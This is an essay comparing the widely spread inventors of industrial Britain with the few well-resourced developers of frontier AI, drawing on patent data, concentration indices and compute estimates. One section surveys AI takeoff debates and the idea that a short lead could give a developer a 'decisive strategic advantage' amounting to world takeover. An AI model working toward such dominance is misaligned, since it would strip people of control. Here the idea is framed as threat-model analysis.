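# Dispersed inventors in the Industrial Revolution and concentrated developers of frontier AI

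## What is being compared, and why might it matter who does the inventing?

Economic historians usually date the Industrial Revolution, the change in how Britain made things, from 1760 to 1830. Over those decades manufacturers took up machines, coal and steam, and found new techniques in textiles, metals, chemicals, food processing and lighting. Some of the most important breakthroughs came earlier, in the first half of the eighteenth century, including steam power, crucible steel and the smelting of iron with coke. Craftsmen, engineers and manufacturers in many separate shops made the improvements.

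By contrast, a handful of very well-funded companies train the most capable AI systems of 2026, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. If the two technologies differ this much in who does the inventing, they may also differ in how fast they advance, how big each step is, and whether anyone can hold them back or direct them.

### The Industrial Enlightenment

Growth before the Industrial Revolution came largely from trade and specialisation, and gains of that kind run into diminishing returns. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has spent much of his career studying why British growth did not die out in the same way. He credits the growth of "useful knowledge", which includes science, engineering, practical mathematics and the unwritten skills of craftsmen. In *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, Mokyr (2024) calls the culture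 and institutions that kept this knowledge growing the Industrial Enlightenment. It was the part of the wider Enlightenment whose members wanted to apply knowledge of nature to production.

Their programme, which went back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, was that researchers should study the parts of nature that bore on practical problems, and that anyone who could use the results should be able to get them with little expense or effort. Mokyr calls this expense and effort "access costs". Encyclopedias and technical dictionaries lowered access costs by recording what craftsmen had until then taught only to their apprentices. Better postal services helped too. Patents also helped to a degree, because an inventor who wanted legal protection had to disclose the technical details.

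Personal contact mattered as well as print. For much of history, the people who knew things (*savants*) and the people who made things (*fabricants*) had moved in separate social circles. In eighteenth-century Britain they met in famous clubs such as the Lunar Society and the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, and in masonic lodges, coffeehouses and taverns in provincial towns. James Watt, the best known of the steam-engine builders, had close ties to two Scottish academics, Joseph Black and John Robison. Mokyr describes these connections as a "small world" network, in which a few links between local cliques allowed an idea to cross the country in only a few steps.

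Science had fewer answers than this might suggest, because natural philosophers had only begun to explore combustion, electricity and the nature of steel. In *Innovation as economic history*, a reappraisal of Mokyr's work, Nuvolari (2026) points out that Mokyr's emblematic figure is the engineer John Smeaton rather than Watt. Smeaton built scale models of waterwheels, ran systematic experiments on them and calculated which design performed best under which conditions, but he was less concerned with why it did.

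Inventors also depended on artisans. Mokyr (2020) stresses in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that a design came to nothing without people who could read the drawings, supply the right materials, scale up a model, and install and repair the machine. Artisans learned their trade from other artisans through apprenticeship, so nobody could buy up the skill and keep it in one building.

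Some historians give culture less weight. Robert Allen explains the same events by prices. Wages in Britain were high and energy was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with coal became profitable there first. Mokyr and his co-authors reply that industry often began in counties with low wages and plenty of skilled mechanics. Nuvolari thinks the two explanations may be complementary. The disagreement matters for any comparison with AI because, if Allen is right, strong incentives drove much of the invention, and the number of people free to try things may have mattered less than Mokyr believes.

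Mokyr also supplied the standard terms for the size of an invention. A macroinvention is a radical new idea without a clear precedent that opens a new line of technology, as the steam engine did. Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", such as Smeaton's better waterwheels. In Mokyr's account, macroinventions owe a lot to luck and respond only weakly to economic incentives, whereas microinventions are systematic, build on one another and respond to the market. He thinks Britain's advantage lay mainly in microinventions.

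### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next fragment, or token, with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

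The arithmetic grows with the number of parameters and with the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Making both numbers ten times larger takes a hundred times as many. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as mathematics or programming and software rewards good results. They also use computing capacity ("compute") to run experiments that never become products and to answer users' requests.

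In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, said that the compute behind the biggest models had grown tenfold nine or ten times since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. He estimated that roughly one big new ability had arrived for every three of those tenfold increases. His account of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, shows why ideas and compute are hard to separate. The technique looks simple in hindsight, but a team trying to build such a model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips and tens of trillions of tokens of text, as well as several other advances that nobody had yet made.

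A British engineer during the Industrial Revolution needed a workshop and some skilled workers to try out an improvement. AI researchers can often test an improvement to large models on a small one, but they need a very large data centre to find out whether it works at full scale.

### Where the comparison comes from

People who argue about the future of AI have used the Industrial Revolution as a model since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how quickly AI would advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts their dispute. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as industry did when various people improved various technologies over decades. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.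 Yudkowsky expected AI to far surpass human intelligence within hours to a few years of researchers building something roughly human-like.

They were arguing about what people now call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the speed of takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, uses world output instead. He predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so on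 Christiano's view the world would go through very visible upheaval before the most extreme stage.

Hanson links a gradual takeoff to many developers through lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large packages rather than many small ones. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a large package. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he reasons that a team that finds a big enough lump might jump far ahead of everyone else, but that most of the value in innovation usually lies in small advances, which no one team can monopolize. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* includes the industrial world as a precedent for this pattern, since it progresses "via lots of little things". Yudkowsky disputes that AI will follow it.

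*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) sets out the gradualist position in its most explicit form in order to argue against it. On this view, AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that acquire one another's technology by trade and theft. It holds that no project can dominate, because others are always close behind and will combine against the leader.

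Lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the leader and its appearance at a follower. If one company's model can first do a certain task in January and a rival's can first do it in July, the lag is six months. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* conjectures that a 30-year lead may have been enough for a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), the ability to take over the world, during and after the Industrial Revolution. If technology now moves ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a short lag is harmless.

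People still use the parallel to argue that AI will change the economy gradually. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did rise sharply, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed and cities grew, so power alone explains only part of the transformation. A feature in the IMF's magazine (2025) accepted that AI may rival steam and electricity, and concluded from the parallel that its full economic impact will take time.

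Critics answer that AI is built differently. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) accepts that hospitals, factories and government archives may adopt AI slowly. It argues that this hardly matters at first, because the decisive use of AI is inside a few AI companies, which use it to build better AI. Those companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own product. In a written exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky made the related objection that human history has no precedent for a mind that can inspect its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies.

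The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The AI Futures Project's own model follows a curve that becomes extremely steep but has no sudden breaks. The slow takeoff described in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) could happen across the whole economy or within one large firm. "Gradual" and "spread among many" are therefore separate claims, which the Industrial Revolution happened to combine. The opposite picture also combines separate claims. Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), starts from a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale, whereas today's frontier developers are few but have large resources.

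Any analogy for AI also calls for caution, because there are enough of them to support nearly any conclusion. Debaters have compared AI to farming, chess programs, the first aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the evolution of humans from apes. The parallel with industrial Britain is more useful if it identifies a mechanism by which having many inventors or few would matter in the same way in both cases.

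### Four meanings of "concentrated"

For that purpose "concentrated" is too vague a word. It can mean at least four things:

- Few organisations do the work.
- Few owners hold the inputs. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, puts much of the emphasis here, on control of the infrastructure that large-scale training requires. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* makes a point about timing: unlike earlier transformations, AI is developing when a few companies already hold great power in digital markets.
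- Few minds work independently. A field can employ a great many people who all try the same thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the AI Futures Project quotes at length, observe that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, while researchers herd around popular ideas and for decades neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems.
- Inventors share few of their results, whether they number five or five thousand.

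A field can be concentrated in one of these senses and not in another. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models has grown and prices have fallen, even though entry is expensive and a few technology giants are present in the market. AI model development has therefore become less concentrated in the first sense. But a new company that rents its computing from one of the giants doesn't increase the number of owners of computing. If it also trains the same kind of model on similar data, it adds little to the number of independent minds. It may publish all of its work or none of it.

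### What might follow from it

Concentration may, first, affect the pace of innovation. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, lists among the conditions for new knowledge a decentralised market for ideas in which no single entity has too much power. By that account, concentration would slow innovation. But a large laboratory can pay for training runs that a thousand small ones could not, and coordination has worked well on some kinds of problem. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) describes how the coordinated economies of postwar Europe did well while they were catching up with known industrial practice, and badly once computers made the direction of progress uncertain. The effect of concentration on AI may depend largely on whether progress comes mostly from scaling up known methods or from finding new ones.

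Concentration may also affect the size of individual jumps. A well-funded company can increase its compute tenfold at once, or save up several improvements and release them together, and outsiders would see a leap. Thousands of independent inventors could hardly do that. But the same company has good reason to find and fix small weaknesses as it goes, which leaves fewer easy gains to arrive all at once. The size of jumps may also depend on the technology itself, whoever develops it, in which case concentration would affect only who gets a large discovery first.

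The effects on containment and steering are the hardest to judge. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, a slow takeoff among many actors leaves time to prepare and many chances to influence events, but has "no real locus of control", while in a fast one a single actor may have full control and almost no warning. A government can find a few companies, inspect them and hold them to a common rule more easily than it can a whole country's workshops. The companies may also be better at keeping secrets, but they may be better at resisting the government too. Power can still end up with a few people when many contribute to an invention. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* describes railways, oil and steel as technologies that very many people helped advance, but that gave enormous power to the few men who brought them to the masses.

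## How widely was invention spread in industrial Britain?

Economic historians long ago stopped crediting the Industrial Revolution to a few heroic inventors, but it is hard to say how many people deserve credit, because most mechanics who improved a machine left no record of it. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, tried to trace at least the best known of these mechanics.

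They sort the work into three levels. Major inventors made the breakthroughs that appear in textbooks. Tweakers debugged existing inventions, adapted them to new uses and combined them with others. Implementers built, installed, ran and repaired the equipment, which took a lot of skill but little originality. The line between tweaking and implementing is blurry because blueprints always left gaps that installers had to fill.

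Watt needed skilled people at every level, from workmen to engineers, to build his steam engine. He wrote in 1765 that his "principal hindrance in erecting engines is always smith-work", and he struggled to find workmen who could fit the parts together. He succeeded partly because he employed talented engineers such as William Murdoch, and partly because the ironmaster John Wilkinson could bore cylinders very accurately.

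### The 759 mechanics and engineers

Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample contains 759 people born between 1660 and 1830. All are men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. The names came from biographical dictionaries of engineers, Samuel Smiles's Victorian biographies, railway websites and histories of particular industries. The sample includes people from these sources who held a patent or were credited with an invention or improvement. It excludes purely commercial figures and most people who left no trace beyond a patent.

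The table shows their main fields. Some totals contain halves because 35 people worked in two fields and count half in each.

| Main field | People | Share of sample | Never patented | Published or joined a scientific or technical society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 193 | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Other engineering | 148 | 19% | 39% | 75% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 12% | 56% | 71% |
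| Iron and other metals | 51 | 7% | 29% | 43% |
| Construction | 42 | 6% | 65% | 68% |
| Medicine and chemicals | 29.5 | 4% | 41% | 71% |
| Ships | 27 | 4% | 30% | 72% |
| Mining | 25.5 | 3% | 59% | 61% |
| Farming | 21 | 3% | 48% | 55% |
| Printing and photography | 19.5 | 3% | 38% | 49% |
| Others | 22.5 | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| All | 759 | 100% | 40% | 52% |

The shares suggest progress in many industries, well beyond cotton and steam, though they partly reflect which trades attracted biographers. One of the main sources, for instance, is a dictionary of civil engineers that over-represents builders of roads and canals.

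Survival bias is a bigger problem, as Meisenzahl and Mokyr say. A mechanic had to do more than good work to enter the record, so 759 is not an estimate of how many people were improving things. The bias also affects the percentages. Publishing a paper or joining a society left a record, and owning a firm probably did too, so the sample likely contains too many authors and owners.

About two-thirds of the inventors whose training is known had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had attended university. In 1814 Parliament repealed the statute that required apprenticeships, but the share who had served one hardly changed among those born after 1800. Skills passed down over successive generations of masters and pupils. The lockmaker Joseph Bramah taught Henry Maudslay, who taught James Nasmyth, and both pupils became famous toolmakers. Skills also moved between trades, and Watt remarked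 in 1794 that many of his craftsmen had trained as millwrights, architects or surveyors.

To check whether the people just below the famous inventors resembled them, Meisenzahl and Mokyr picked out 72 "stars" from their own sample, all of whom appear in two earlier books by Mokyr. The stars had learned their trades in much the same way, with about two-thirds of those with known training having served apprenticeships. They patented a good deal more:

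| Patents held | People in full sample | Share of full sample | Share of stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 304 | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 192 | 25% | 17% |
| 2–5 | 185 | 24% | 28% |
| 6–10 | 43 | 6% | 15% |
| More than 10 | 35 | 5% | 21% |

Just over 40% of the sample never took out a patent. Cost was one reason, and many engineers also disapproved of patents on principle. Smeaton took out only one patent in a career full of inventions and lived very well as a consultant. Many others also profited from their improvements by earning a reputation that brought in commissions, or by gaining a short head start on competitors. The Society of Arts, a private body founded in 1754, offered prizes on condition that the winner did not patent the invention.

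Some inventors kept their methods secret. Titus Salt never patented his process for working alpaca wool and became the richest man in Bradford. John Braithwaite, who recovered goods from shipwrecks, kept his diving machine under lock and key. But 38% of the sample published something, and 52% either published or belonged to a scientific or technical society. Some were secretive at one time and published at another. The instrument maker Edward Troughton hid an important part of his method for years, then described it in a paper to the Royal Society and won a medal for it.

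Textiles were different. Rivals could copy a textile machine fairly easily by taking it apart, so inventors had more reason to patent, and only 19% of textile tweakers never patented. Few published or joined societies. Improving a machine took dexterity, luck and perseverance more than learning. Richard Arkwright, who built his fortune on cotton spinning, had trained as a wigmaker, and Edmund Cartwright, who invented a power loom, was a clergyman. Meisenzahl and Mokyr conclude that Allen, who relies heavily on textiles, generalises from an exception. Their criticism is partly fair, but textile inventors are the largest single group in their own sample.

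### Why a skilled few per cent?

Meisenzahl and Mokyr's main claim is that the crucial group was the top 3 to 5% of the workforce by skill, including engineers, mechanics, millwrights, chemists, instrument makers, and the best carpenters and metalworkers. They judge that this group numbered in the tens of thousands, but they could not count it because nearly all of these people are impossible to trace. In their conclusion they also write that "a few thousand individuals" may have played a crucial role, presumably meaning the more creative part of the group.

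They argue that artisans could not have produced the Industrial Revolution alone, because Europe had had sophisticated craft economies since the late Middle Ages. If small improvements by craftsmen had been enough, it's hard to see why the revolution didn't come before the second half of the eighteenth century. They think that a series of microinventions with no new principle behind it runs into diminishing returns. Great inventors could not have done so alone either. Leonardo da Vinci designed many machines, but they remained curiosities without people who could build and debug them.

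If the levels depend on one another in this way, a country with enough skilled mechanics can also benefit from macroinventions made elsewhere. Britain adopted the French continuous paper-making machine and the French process for making soda. Skilled British mechanics, in turn, found work all over the Continent, even though the law forbade them to emigrate until 1824.

Mowery (2012), in his *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"*, praises the data but doubts some of the inferences. His most important objection is that the sample contains only successful tweakers, and probably only the most successful. Nobody knows how many people tried and failed in each industry. If a higher proportion succeeded in cotton or steam than elsewhere, that would support Allen's view that these technologies were unusually fertile. Mowery also finds no clear rule for separating tweakers from inventors,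 and the stars blur the distinction further because they are drawn from the tweaker sample. He also wants more comparison between countries before accepting that Britain had a special advantage in tweaking.

These objections weaken the explanation of British success more than they weaken the claim that many people worked on inventions. Adding the failures would only increase the number of people who tried. But the missing rule matters for the claim about complementarity, which depends on clearly distinguishing the people who had the big ideas from the people who made them work.

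### Other ways of counting

Anton Howes, a historian of innovation, has built a separate list of British innovators. An early version covered 677 people active between 1651 and 1851. *Innovators working together* (van Dulken, 2016) reports that Howes found at least 83% of them shared their innovations in some way. That is well above Meisenzahl and Mokyr's 52%, but Howes also counts people who lectured about innovation, funded it or advised on it, according to his blog, *Capitalism's Cradle*.

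Howes later extended the list to more than 1,000 people, going back to 1551. Economics Detective (2017), a podcast that interviewed him, notes that a large fraction of them invented things outside their own field. His examples include a carpenter who transformed clockmaking, a lawyer who developed artillery, and an art dealer who sold his collection to pay for the first underwater telegraph line. If outsiders could do this, a list of the established people in a trade would miss many who might improve it.

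Patent records give much larger numbers. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, matched 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849 to 8,328 different inventors, who averaged about one and a half patents each. Hanlon finds that engineers, a new profession, hardly appear in the patent records before 1760. They accounted for about 10% of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% in the 1840s and just under 30% in the 1860s.

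Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each. They worked across more kinds of technology than other inventors and took partners more often. Becoming an engineer also seems to have increased an inventor's output. Bramah patented first as a cabinet maker, later as an engine maker, and from 1795 as an engineer. Hanlon compares such inventors before and after the change and finds that they produced about 0.25 more patents a year once they were listed as engineers, against an average of 0.32. Part of this increase is automatic, because the new occupation is recorded only when the inventor takes out a patent. When Hanlon leaves out the first year, the increase falls to about 0.07.

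So invention was becoming a job for specialists, which is a mild form of concentration. The specialists still averaged only about two patents each, and at mid-century people who did not call themselves engineers produced most patents.

In *Invention and Technological Leadership during the Industrial Revolution*, Hallmann, Rosenberger and Yavuz (2021) compare Britain with France using French patents, which came in one kind for new inventions and another for ideas brought in from abroad. Most imported ideas came from Britain, so the patents for them show roughly which industries British inventors were active in. French inventors were active in the same industries, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two kinds of patent across industries. Hallmann, Rosenberger and Yavuz conclude that invention sped up in both countries together.

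Britain led France in some technologies and trailed it in others. Hallmann and colleagues estimate that Britain was about three times as inventive as France in spinning and steam engines, that France was about twice as inventive in watches and hydraulic pumps, and that the two were level in chemical products. These ratios are less precise than they look, because they assume, based on historical case studies, that the countries were equal in applied science and mathematics. Still, the French can hardly have been mere imitators, and a count of British inventors alone leaves out many of the people who were advancing industrial technology.

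Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, test Mokyr's explanation for Britain's faster growth, that knowledge was easier to get there. They estimate how hard it was to get from the pattern of patents, using a model in which people take up research in a technology if they can learn what they need easily enough. They then check the estimates against Google Books. In fields where knowledge seems to have been easier to get in Britain, printers had also produced more on the subject in English than in French.

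In their simulations, Britain gains about half a percentage point of extra growth a year over the first few decades, falling to about 0.1 points after three decades. The actual gap in industrial growth was between 0.6 and 1.2 points in the early nineteenth century, so access explains a meaningful part of it but not all. France had more potential inventors because its population was larger, but in the model Britain's cheaper access to knowledge more than offsets this. On these estimates, the number of people with access to the relevant knowledge mattered more than total population.

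### Concentrated by place, class and patent

Inventors were unevenly spread across Britain. *Innovation, localized externalities, and the British Industrial Revolution, 1700–1850* (Gragnolati and Nuvolari, 2023) locates 12,021 patents across 85 counties. Middlesex, which here includes the City of London, had the most inventors, followed by Lancashire. A single county's share of inventors peaked at 50% in engines and 38% in textiles. Between 1700 and 1750, about 90% of counties had practically no engine inventors. Inventors who showed unpatented work at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had almost the same geographic distribution, so the pattern does not just reflect who patented.

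The concentration index (HHI) can measure the difference between concentration by place and by person. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one holder has everything. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal holders. A county with half of all engine inventors adds 50² = 2,500 to the index, so these inventors were at least as concentrated as if they had been split equally among four counties. If Hanlon's 8,328 inventors had held equal shares of all patents, the index across individuals would have been 1.2. The real shares were unequal, but the index would still be under 100 as long as nobody held more than 1% of the patents, and a share that large would have required well over a hundred patents.

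Clustering may even have helped the independent inventors. Gragnolati and Nuvolari use a statistical model to separate the effect of a county's fixed attractions, such as its industry and access to coal, from the effect of inventors who already lived there. The presence of other inventors attracted almost no one early in the period but became a major influence later, and ordinary inventors attracted others at least as strongly as elite ones did. The data cannot show exactly what inventors gained from one another, but the result is consistent with people moving to be near many potential collaborators and rivals rather than to learn from an eminent inventor such as Watt.

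Class was a greater barrier. A patent cost the equivalent of £107,000 to £178,000 in 2010 prices, and 72% of the names in the patent records appear only once. In Hanlon's data, men who described themselves as gentlemen or esquires account for about a fifth of all entries, more than engineers do, and many of them were probably amateurs. Patent counts therefore overstate the share of inventors who were rich. Biographical samples overstate the share who were distinguished, and neither source contains much information about clever mechanics who had no money and no biographer. Women barely appear in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample, and many factory workers were still illiterate in 1850.

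Patents still mattered, and a few people held very important ones. Watt's patent gave him and his partner Matthew Boulton legal control over an important improvement to the steam engine until 1800. In Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample, 35 people had more than ten patents each. Billington (2021), in *What explains patenting behaviour during Britain's Industrial Revolution?*, finds that skilled patentees used the patent system intensively and often for more valuable inventions.

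Most patents, however, gave weak control. Courts disliked monopolies, and competitors often infringed or challenged profitable patents. John Kay nearly ruined himself defending his patents on the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. Arkwright lost his patent in court, which left others free to use his invention, but he was far enough ahead technically to die rich anyway.

### One or two countries at a time

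Compared across countries, invention looks very concentrated in industrial Britain. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in the English Wikipedia, with the date and country of each. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than 10% of the world's people, have produced half of all innovations. Britain led from the Industrial Revolution through the nineteenth century, and the United States had overtaken it by the early twentieth.

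Buera and colleagues' counts come from Wikipedia, which might favour English-speaking countries. They compare the counts with patent applications from 1970 to 1999 and find no systematic bias of that kind, but this comparison can't test the eighteenth-century data. Wikipedia is also much more likely to have an article on a steam engine than on a minor improvement to a loom, so the data over-represent macroinventions and mostly omit Meisenzahl and Mokyr's tweakers.

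Still, the concentration of invention is too strong to dismiss, and it holds for private inventors as well as for universities and governments. Mathematics and literature, where patents play no role, are also far more concentrated than population or output. Buera and colleagues think this suggests that creative people gain from being near one another. They also find that growth in other countries tends to rise after the leading country innovates more, so the benefits of invention spread much more widely than invention itself.

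Britain's share of the world's inventions doesn't show who decided which inventions to pursue. The share could be equally large whether no person or office directed the country's inventors or one royal workshop produced every British invention.

### What "dispersed" can fairly mean

Invention in industrial Britain was widely spread in the sense that many people could decide what to try, though it was not open to everyone and did not happen everywhere. Of the people in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample whose livelihood is known, 78% owned a business or worked for themselves for at least part of their careers. Even if the sample contains too many owners, a mechanic with an idea that one employer disliked could often take it to another or set up alone.

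In cement, for example, three inventors built on one another's work without needing anyone's permission. Joseph Aspdin patented an early Portland cement in 1824. His son William found a much better process in the early 1840s and did not patent it. Within about two years Isaac Johnson, who was following the same idea, had a superior product. When the younger Aspdin went bankrupt in 1855, Johnson acquired his cement works.

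The low cost of many experiments helped invention spread. John Kennedy, who co-owned a Manchester cotton mill, made several adjustments to the spinning mule that let it produce finer yarn, and did not patent them. A mill owner who wanted to try similar changes already had the machines. Large new inventions tended to cost more. Henry Fourdrinier and his brother spent £60,000 on the continuous paper-making machine and never recovered the money, because competitors copied the machine.

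Invention in industrial Britain was dispersed in the sense that thousands of people could each decide to try an improvement, and most improvements cost little enough that they could afford a failed attempt. These people came from a skilled minority and were clustered in a few regions.

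## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

The concentration index for British patentees was probably under 100. For AI it ranges from about 490 to 10,000, depending on what one counts. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, in this case five. If one firm held 60% and the other four 10% each, the index would be 3,600 + 400 = 4,000, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized firms. Regulators in the United States call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

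### Developers, countries and chip makers

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts many steps of the AI supply chain on this scale. The table lists some of them, from least to most concentrated.

| What is counted | Largest share | Index | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations releasing frontier models, 2025 | n/a | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one platform, July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
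| Cloud computing, 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Countries releasing frontier models, 2026 to July | n/a | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for organisations comes from a public database that lists 164 frontier models for 2025. It corresponds to about twenty equal developers, more than the handful of companies people usually picture, because a count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as the best one. Suppose 20 organisations each release one model in a year, and only four of those models are near the top. The index across all 20 organisations is 20 × 5² = 500, close to the real figure, but across the four with models near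 the top it is 4 × 25² = 2,500. Counting releases also gives a company with ten small variants ten times the weight of a company with one very good model.

Patent counts have the same flaw, since they count a small change to a loom the same as Watt's engine. The count of releases is therefore probably the fairest number to compare with the British one, and even it is about five times as high. The units differ, though, because a patentee was usually one person and a developer may employ thousands. The organisation still seems the better unit for AI, because researchers need their employer's chips to try something at full scale.

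By country, the 2026 index suggests fewer than two equal holders, the United States and China, but it is based on only 23 models, so a few releases could change it a lot. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%. Those two shares alone give an index of 48² + 41² = 3,985, equivalent to about two and a half equal countries. This concentration is high, but in Wikipedia's record of inventions, one or two countries produced half of the world's innovations for three centuries.

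The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, handled about 66% of its activity in July 2026. But *The finances of AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenRouter's customers are presumably more willing than most to shop around for a cheap model, so its figures probably understate the leaders' dominance.

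Chips are far more concentrated than models on any of these measures. One company sells about 86% of the specialised chips that run AI, which puts the index for that market at no less than about 86² = 7,396. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. That is a fair point about supply, but it depends partly on measuring developers' shares by releases or by use on one platform, and measuring them by computing power gives a higher index.

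### Who has the computing power?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
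| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Squaring and adding the shares gives an index of about 2,220, the same as for four and a half developers of equal size. This is much closer to the popular picture, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only the largest American developers, so the index leaves out everyone else, including all Chinese companies.

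Including everyone else's computing power changes the result a lot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers used about 38% of that capacity, and their squared shares add only about 325 to a worldwide index. The other chips ran systems such as advertising and recommendation, models for biology and robotics, and the products of smaller language-model companies. Which number is more useful, 2,220 or 325, depends on whether the owners of those other chips could and would use them for frontier development.

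The leading companies' share of the world's compute may grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If two companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock kept tripling each year, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the leaders can grow this fast for long, because global chip production would soon limit them.

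Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. These figures measure ownership, not use. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three-quarters of Google's compute runs on chips it designed, while the other large cloud companies depend mostly on Nvidia.

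OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing infrastructure, and Anthropic rents some of it from direct rivals. It rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of SpaceXAI's data centres and part of another. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, worries about this arrangement, in which the same companies supply the infrastructure, build models, invest in other developers and compete with their own customers. So far the owners have evidently preferred collecting rent to keeping a competitor out. But counting developers overstates their independence when some of them depend on a rival's chips.

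### Why so few can take part

The price of a single training run is the best-known barrier to developing frontier AI, but it is not the largest. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run to date has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which many large companies could afford once.

They would also have to find out what to run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, generating training data, and models that were never released.

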